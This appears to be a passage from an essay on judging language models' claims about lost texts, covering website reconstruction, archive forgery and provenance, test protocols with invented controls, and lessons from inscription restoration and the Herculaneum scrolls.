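*Reconstructing Websites for the Lazy Webmaster*, by McCown, Smith and colleagues, describes Warrick, a program that rebuilds lost websites. Given a site's address, Warrick looks for stored copies in the Internet Archive and in the caches of three search engines, which at the time kept temporary copies of pages. It then looks for the pages that each recovered page links to.

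In August 2005, the researchers tested Warrick on 24 websites that were still online. They downloaded each site and then rebuilt it as if it had vanished, which let them compare every file with the original. They summarised each result with three numbers:

(changed files / original files, missing files / original files, added files / recovered files)

Suppose a site has 100 files. Warrick recovers 50 identical files and 20 changed ones, misses 30, and also finds five old files that are no longer part of the site. The result is (0.20, 0.30, 0.07), because 20% of the site's files are changed, 30% are missing, and five of the 75 recovered files, or 7%, are added.

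On average, Warrick recovered 68% of a site's files, and about 30% of the recovered files differed from the originals. Most of the changed text files were nearly identical to the originals, sharing at least 75% of their ten-word sequences.

If a site is really lost, nobody can tell which files have changed. But Warrick logs where it found each file and, if available, the stored copy's date. The dates matter because a rebuilt site may combine pages from different months that were never online together. Warrick also marks the files it couldn't find as missing, whereas a model asked for a missing page might make one up.

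### How easily a web archive can be faked

Even a saved web page with a date and an address may be a forgery. In 2023 a researcher at the Harvard Library Innovation Lab asked ChatGPT to invent a 1998 "About" page for the lab's website and put it in a WARC file, the standard format for web archives. The page looked convincing, but the file lacked the page's address, gave the wrong lengths for its contents and had made-up hashes. When the researcher asked it to add the address and change the page's title, ChatGPT did both on the first try.

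The model made those errors because it couldn't do the calculations. Current models can write and run programs, so they could easily produce a valid file. The lab suggests that archives sign their files cryptographically. A signature would show who vouched for a file and that nobody had changed it since, but the signer could still have made up the page. For a vanished newspaper site, a snapshot from the Wayback Machine's own servers is therefore much better evidence than a WARC file from an unknown person.

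### What to keep with a model's answer

A historian who wants others to be able to test a model's claim should save more than the answer:

| What to keep | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The exact model name and version | A product's name can stay the same when the model behind it changes |
| The weights, if they are public, and their hash | Others can run the same model and confirm that it is the same |
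| The full prompt, with any hidden instructions and earlier messages | The wording may have suggested the answer |
| The settings, including temperature, amount of reasoning and whether search was on | They affect how much the answers vary and whether the model could have looked something up |
| Every answer, including refusals | A selected answer can look far more convincing than the whole set |
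| The date and time | They show which later documents could not have influenced the answer |

Keeping every answer is especially important. Suppose a model knows nothing about the mill but gives March 1931 as the closing date in 5% of its attempts. If a historian asks 50 times, the chance of getting that date at least once is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 92%

If the historian already suspected March 1931 and published only the answer that matched, readers would think the model had confirmed it.

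These records are less useful if nobody can run the model again. In a 2007 presentation, *The Reliability, Accuracy and Authenticity of Digital Records*, Duranti argued that we can't preserve digital records, only the ability to reproduce them. Reproducing a model's answers depends on having its weights. Anthropic has promised to keep its models' weights, but that promise doesn't oblige it to let outsiders run old models.

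The essay on vale.rocks notes that some models can no longer be tested, including the version of GPT-3.5 that ChatGPT launched with in 2022. It cites a proposal by Johnson and Obradovich (2024) that developers run outdated models on request and charge users for the cost, but expresses doubt that companies would agree. It also points out that companies have a legal reason to retire models that reproduce their training texts word for word. Those models are the most likely to contain a usable copy of a lost text. For now, a historian who needs a claim to remain testable should probably use a model with downloadable weights and keep a copy of them.

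### When a reconstruction comes back as evidence

Suppose a local history website publishes a model's version of the lost newspaper report without explaining where it came from. Search engines index the page, the Wayback Machine saves it, another author cites it in a book, and a crawler then collects it as training data for a new model. A historian who later asks that model about the mill may get the same date, and may also find it in the web page, the archived snapshot and the book. All four depend on the first model's answer, so their agreement adds no support for the date, but someone who didn't know this could easily mistake them for independent sources.

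Archiving the page could make things worse. Archivists can't test every record they receive, and a forgery gains credibility from the genuine records around it, as it did in ancient record offices. The snapshot would be authentic because the website did publish that text. Its date would at least show that the page appeared after the first model's answer, so a careful historian would not count it as independent evidence unless it named an older source.

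A label reduces the risk only if it stays with the text. A warning at the top of a web page gets separated from the text when someone copies a single sentence or a developer's software splits the page into pieces for training. It would be safer to mark each reconstructed passage with the model's name and the date, and to give it a different identifier from the lost article's, as the Irish project does with its replacements. A random marker string would also help researchers search for the reconstruction in training data.

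A historian can avoid most of the risk by depositing the model's answers with a library and publishing only a hash of the file, rather than putting the reconstruction online. If a copy of the newspaper turns up in 20 years, the hash will prove that the answers haven't changed since the hash was published, and no crawler will have collected them in the meantime. But other researchers would have to ask the library to see the answers, so someone who might have recognised a sentence from another newspaper may never see it.

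## Can accuracy on surviving texts be extended to lost ones?

A copy of the lost newspaper may never turn up, but a historian can test the model's accuracy on similar texts that survive. Scholars judge Athenaeus this way, by comparing his quotations with books that still exist. But whatever helped a text survive may also have made it easier for a model to memorize.

### A test on texts that have left the web

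This test works best with texts that have disappeared from the public web but that the tester still has a copy of. Crawlers keep collecting a newspaper that is still online, so a new model may train on more copies of it than of one that went offline in 2019.

A tester could find such texts by retrying the addresses of saved pages, as in the download test in *RefinedGAW*. Its figures imply that about 59% of the sampled PDFs did not download, though some of those were probably still online or had moved.

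A limited search found no study that had tested models on deleted pages held in an archive. The following protocol is therefore a proposal:

1. Choose surviving texts that match the lost one in age, genre and language, and in the number of traces they have left, such as citations, reviews and quotations.
2. Write questions in the same form as those about the lost text, and fix the scoring rules before asking any of them.
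3. Turn off web search, ask each question in a new conversation and keep every answer.
4. Score existence, substance and wording separately.

The number of traces matters because models are more accurate about well-documented subjects. Age can matter just as much. *Priced Guidance* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Opus 5 received only the titles of 849 AI papers featured on Hugging Face and had to describe each paper's problem, method and findings. Another model scored the descriptions from 0 to 100, and the average was 87.9 for papers from November 2025 but 52.6 for papers from December, presumably because few of the December papers were in the training data. A tester who used the November papers to predict accuracy on the December ones would have overestimated the average score by about 35 points.

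A score of 52.6 is also surprisingly high for papers the model may never have trained on. The model probably guessed a lot from the titles, even though the researchers cut off any subtitle after a colon. Questions about substance should therefore cover details that can't be guessed from the title.

A model needs separate scores for recognizing a text, summarizing it and quoting it, because it can do well on one task and badly on another. Of 50 surviving newspaper articles, it might correctly identify 45 as real, get the main point of 20 right and reproduce a full sentence from only one. The last figure is the most relevant to a historian who wants to quote a lost article.

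Suppose the model makes 200 claims about the substance of the surviving articles, and 120 are correct. Its accuracy is 60%, and the usual formula gives a 95% interval of

0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 200) = 0.60 ± 0.07

or about 53–67%. This assumes that the claims are independent, which they won't be if several come from each article. If the 200 claims come from 20 articles, ten from each, and the results for claims about the same article have a correlation of 0.3, they are worth only

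200 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) = 54

independent claims. The interval then widens to about 47–73%. It would be better to ask one or two questions about each of many articles than ten questions about each of a few.

### Invented works as controls

A historian who doesn't know whether a lost work existed also needs to know how often the model describes works that never existed. The tester should therefore mix invented works in with the real ones.

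Suppose the model describes 70% of the real works and 30% of the invented ones, and declines to describe the rest. A description has a likelihood ratio of 0.70 / 0.30 = 2.3, which raises a 50% probability that the work existed to 70%. If the historian started at 10%, the same description would raise the probability only to 21%. A refusal has a ratio of 0.30 / 0.70, which lowers a 50% probability to 30%.

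If the 30% rate for invented works comes from a sample of 100, its 95% confidence interval is about 21–39%. Within that range, the same description could raise a 50% probability to anywhere from 64% to 77%.

Good controls are hard to make. *HalluLens* (2025) describes inventing names by mixing parts of existing ones, as in the made-up animal "Penapis lusitanica", or by having a language model make them up. Mixing is probably safer here, since models tend to treat names made up by other models as plausible. *PhantomBench* also combines parts of real terms, then discards any result that appears in a huge collection of web text.

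Invented names need to be checked because they may turn out to be real. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) reports how often real and invented names occurred in the public training data of the Pythia models. Depending on the category, the median real name occurred between 112 and 1,989 times and the median invented one no more than twice. For most commercial models, nobody outside the company can count names this way. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats its invented names as deliberately unfamiliar, not as proven to be absent from the training data. For an invented newspaper, the tester should at least check press directories, because a town's name followed by *Gazette* has a good chance of being real.

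The invented names should also sound as believable as the real ones. Otherwise the model could decline to answer just because a name sounds odd, and the test would overstate its ability to recognise real works. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) addresses this by including real places whose names sound invented, such as Vanuatu, alongside the made-up Karvistan. A tester could do the same with a few real newspapers that have strange names.

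### Are survivors easier to remember?

The main objection to the protocol is that surviving texts probably had more copies than lost ones, so models memorize them better. A model that is 60% accurate on surviving texts could therefore be much less accurate on lost ones.

A tester can remove part of this bias by choosing texts that survived for reasons unrelated to their popularity. For example, a library that saved every page of a newspaper's website on one day would have articles that hardly anyone read. A public archive that saves the pages people link to would have fewer of them.

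If the sample still has too many well-documented texts, the tester can weight the results. Suppose that half of the 200 claims are about articles with many traces, and 80 of those 100 are correct. The other 100 are about articles with few traces, and 40 are correct. If 90% of the lost newspaper's articles left few traces, the expected accuracy is

0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.40 = 44%

instead of 60%. If the historian is interested in one article that left few traces, the relevant figure is 40%, with an interval of about 30–50% because it rests on only 100 claims. Closer matching leaves fewer texts to test.

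A tester can calculate worst-case bounds without assuming anything about how the missing texts differ from the surviving ones. For example, a tester might have 700 of a website's 1,000 articles and find that the model is right about 60% of them. The model's accuracy on the whole site would then be 42% if it were wrong about all 300 lost articles, and 72% if it were right about all of them. For the lost articles alone, the bounds are 0% and 100%, so without further assumptions the test gives no information about the model's accuracy on them.

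Two assumptions narrow the range. If the model is no more accurate on lost articles than on surviving ones, its accuracy on lost articles is at most 60%. If it does at least as well as guessing, and guesses are right 10% of the time, its accuracy is at least 10%. Either assumption could be wrong. The model could be unusually accurate about an article that thousands of people copied before its publisher withdrew it. It could also do worse than guessing if it learned a false account of the lost article.

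The historian can also calculate how much accuracy would fall if the model recalled lost articles less often. With the invented rates used earlier (90% accuracy for recalled answers and 5% for confabulated ones), an overall accuracy of 60% means about 65% of answers come from recall. If the model recalled lost articles only half as often, its accuracy on them would be 32.5%.

None of these methods can correct for a difference that nobody has recorded. A newspaper might have deleted an article because of a legal complaint, and a developer might have removed it from the training data for the same reason. A surviving article with the same date, subject and number of citations would then look like a perfect match for the deleted one, even though the model had trained only on the surviving one. Average accuracy also can't show which of the model's claims about the lost article are correct.

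### Hiding letters in ancient inscriptions

The closest established practice comes from programs that restore damaged inscriptions. Nobody can score a restoration of letters that are really missing, so in *Restoring and attributing ancient texts using deep neural networks*, Assael, Sommerschield and colleagues (2022) hid one to ten letters of undamaged text and had their model, Ithaca, restore them. They tested it with 7,811 ancient Greek inscriptions that were not in its training data.

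Ithaca's first suggestion was right 61.8% of the time, and its top 20 included the right answer 78.3% of the time. Two graduate students of ancient history, who could search the training inscriptions for similar wording, were right 25.3% of the time. When they also had Ithaca's 20 suggestions, they were right 71.7% of the time. The students restored only part of the test set, at a pace of about 50 restorations in two hours, so experienced specialists with more time might have done better without Ithaca.

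A later model, Aeneas, does the same for Latin. According to Google DeepMind's *Aeneas transforms how historians connect the past* (2025), Aeneas's top 20 suggestions included the right answer 73% of the time for gaps of up to ten letters. This fell to 58% when Aeneas was not given the length of the gap, so a test that always supplied the length would overstate its accuracy on the many stones where the length is unknown.

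Twenty-three historians also tried Aeneas on 60 inscriptions from the test set. ZME Science reports that they got 39% of the letters wrong on their own and 21% wrong with Aeneas's predictions, a lower error rate than Aeneas had alone. In both studies, the historians did best when they could choose among the model's suggestions. A historian who knows the town may likewise be able to reject some of a chatbot's claims about its newspaper, though these tests don't show how much that would help.

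It is less clear how well the results carry over to letters that are really lost. The test covered only gaps of one to ten letters, which make up 83% of those in Ithaca's data. Assael and colleagues also gave each length equal weight. This made the comparison with the students fair, but it means that 61.8% is not Ithaca's expected accuracy on a typical gap. To estimate that, a tester would have to weight each length by how common it is. Real damage may also affect the words around a gap, leaving less context than in an undamaged text.

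For real gaps, a model's restoration can only be compared with what scholars have proposed. In an Athenian treaty with 378 missing letters, Ithaca's restoration differed from the standard edition in 45 places and an older model's in 74. But the edition's version is also a restoration, so a difference isn't necessarily an error. Ithaca's training data include such restorations too, so it could be repeating scholars' guesses. Historians call the mistake of treating a guess as evidence "history from square brackets", after the marks that editors put around restored words. Assael and colleagues reply that Ithaca offers suggestions, not certainties. That defence is reasonable, but it doesn't help estimate how often the suggestions are right where the text is lost.

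These tests measure inference, so they use inscriptions that the model was not trained on. A test of recall needs texts that were probably in the training data, because a historian who asks about a lost article hopes the model was trained on it.

### How scholars check the Herculaneum scrolls

The eruption of Vesuvius in 79 CE carbonised a library of papyrus scrolls at Herculaneum, and unrolling the scrolls can destroy them. Researchers now scan the closed scrolls with X-rays, trace and flatten the layers on a computer, and use a machine-learning model to mark where there seems to be ink. The ink still exists, so the scrolls are not lost in the way a vanished newspaper is, but until recently nobody could check a reading by looking at the ink.

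The Vesuvius Challenge (2024), a public competition to read the scrolls, announced that a team had recovered 15 columns of text from one of them. Papyrologists had examined the entries independently, without knowing who made them, and a technical team had rerun the code. Different entrants using different models on the same stretch of papyrus had also produced very similar images.

This agreement is better evidence than agreement between chatbots because the models couldn't complete a plausible Greek phrase. They had no training on letters or words and detected ink in tiny areas, each about 0.6 mm across in a more recent version.

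The competition also gives a clear example of accuracy that did not carry over. Hundreds of teams had trained models on fragments that broke off during earlier attempts to open scrolls and whose ink was visible in photographs. The best models did very well on the fragments but seemed not to work on the sealed scroll until one entrant, Youssef Nader, found a way to adapt them. The fragments were a closer match to the scroll than most historians could hope to find for a lost newspaper, and the failure was discovered only because the models could be tested on the scroll itself.

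A model's accuracy can sometimes carry over to material it wasn't trained on. Angelotti, Parsons and colleagues (2026), in *Complete virtual unwrapping and reading of a rolled Herculaneum papyrus*, report that a model trained only on fragments found the first traces of ink in two other sealed scrolls. After more training, it helped them read everything that survives of one of these, PHerc. 1667, the first Herculaneum scroll anyone had read completely without opening it.

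Nine papyrologists transcribed the text. They accepted a reading only if the computer had followed the papyrus layer closely, the letters looked the same in repeated images, and the papyrologists either endorsed it independently or reached a consensus on it. They put a dot under each uncertain letter and square brackets around any text they restored where the papyrus was gone. About 33 of the 860 square centimetres of writing had traces of ink that they could not read with confidence. *Scholarly Editing and AI* recommends that editions of such texts also identify the scan, the piece of papyrus and the version of the model behind each passage, because readers can't check the original by eye.

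Agreement between teams did not always settle a reading. *Writing seen in PHerc. 306B, for the first time in 2000 years* (Henderson and Nicolardi, 2026) describes a scroll in which several teams found the same eight letters, τοδιαυτο. The papyrologists disagreed for almost a month about what came next, which might have been a mu or a nu. A clearer image then revealed a stroke that convinced them it was an alpha followed by an iota. The words probably mean "that which is in itself desirable", an expression with parallels in Aristotle and other philosophers. A language model might have correctly suggested this phrase from the first eight letters, but its suggestion would have come from those philosophers' books and not from the scroll.

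### Predictions sealed before a copy is opened

The 2023 reading later passed a stronger test, when a sharper scan made the ink in that scroll directly visible. Vesuvius Challenge's *We read an entire scroll* (2026) reports that the visible ink matched the earlier text "one-to-one". The 2023 reading was already public, so nobody could have adjusted it to fit the new scan.

A historian could set up a similar test for a language model. Suppose a local newspaper's website closed in 2018, but a library has bound volumes of the printed paper that nobody has digitised. The model may have trained on the website's articles. The historian picks some issues at random, asks the model what the paper reported in them, and deposits the answers and scoring rules with someone else before anyone opens the volumes. The printed articles may differ from the online versions, so the test would check substance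 better than exact wording.

The historian also needs to know how many predictions would come true by guesswork, and could estimate this by having someone who knows the town but has not seen the issues answer the same questions. Suppose that person gets 5 of 20 right and the model gets 12. If the model were only guessing, with an independent 25% chance of being right on each question, it would get at least 12 right about 0.1% of the time. The model would almost certainly have some information about the paper that the local guesser lacked, though that information might have come from other documents.

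If the newspaper was never online in any form, the model probably did not train on it. The model could still get some answers right from other sources or by inference, so a sealed test on such a newspaper would help estimate the guessing rate used as the lower bound above.

A bound volume is still a surviving text, but it may have survived only because a library kept everything its local newspaper printed. Its survival would then have little to do with how many copies of each article were on the web, so a test on its articles should give a less biased result than a test on pages that a web archive saved because many people linked to them.
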